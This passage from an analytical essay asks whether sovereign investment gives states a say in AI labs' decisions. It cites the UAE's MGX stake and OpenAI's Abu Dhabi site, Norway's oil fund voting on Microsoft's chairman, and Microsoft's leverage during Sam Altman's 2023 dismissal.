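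OpenAI's choice of Abu Dhabi is the case that most suggests investment gives a host country a say. MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024 and in Stargate in January 2025, and in May 2025 OpenAI named the UAE as the first partner in its program for foreign governments. The investments may have helped the UAE become the first partner, but the country also offered land, electricity and a landlord ready to build. Within months, OpenAI also announced projects in Norway and Britain without any known investment from either government.

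Norway is a clearer test of what a state can do with shareholder votes. Its oil fund is one of Microsoft's largest shareholders and held about 1.35% of the company in mid-2025, worth some $50 billion. That December, the fund opposed Satya Nadella's re-election as chairman and supported a proposal for a report on human rights risks in the countries where Microsoft operates. Nadella kept the post and the proposal failed. Four months later, Microsoft took over most of the capacity at Narvik, and Norway's shares gave it no known say in that decision.

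Investors without votes have occasionally had a large effect on a lab. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow, most of the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Microsoft's influence came from its ability to give OpenAI's staff jobs and computing power. A Gulf fund could offer the money, but it would find it much harder to offer jobs that several hundred researchers would want to take.

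OpenAI's prospectus should provide better evidence. If OpenAI lists in the United States in 2027, it will have to disclose its important contracts, as Anthropic and Nscale did. A clause tying Emirati money to capacity in Abu Dhabi would show that investment can influence where a lab builds. It would be much more surprising to find a clause about the models themselves.
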